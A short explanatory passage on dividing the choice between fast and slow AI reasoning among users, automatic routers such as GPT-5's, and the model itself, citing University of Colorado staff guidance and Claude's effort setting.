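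Users who choose between fast and slow reasoning themselves are also responsible for a wrong choice. The University of Colorado advises its staff to use Instant for drafting emails, summarizing short documents and answering simple factual questions, and to expect High to take from several seconds to a minute or more. Staff who follow this advice sort requests by kind, much as GPT-5's router sorted them by type and complexity. Either method would classify an altered version of a famous puzzle as a simple question.

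Users know the stakes of a question, which a router can't see from the question itself. The same question about a drug dose could come from a student writing an essay or from a nurse about to give the drug. The system has more evidence than the user does about its own chance of being right, from its internal activity and its record on similar questions. Claude's effort level partly divides the decision this way, with the user setting how much reasoning is worthwhile and the model deciding on each request. This works only if the model is good at estimating when it needs to reason, which the user can't check.
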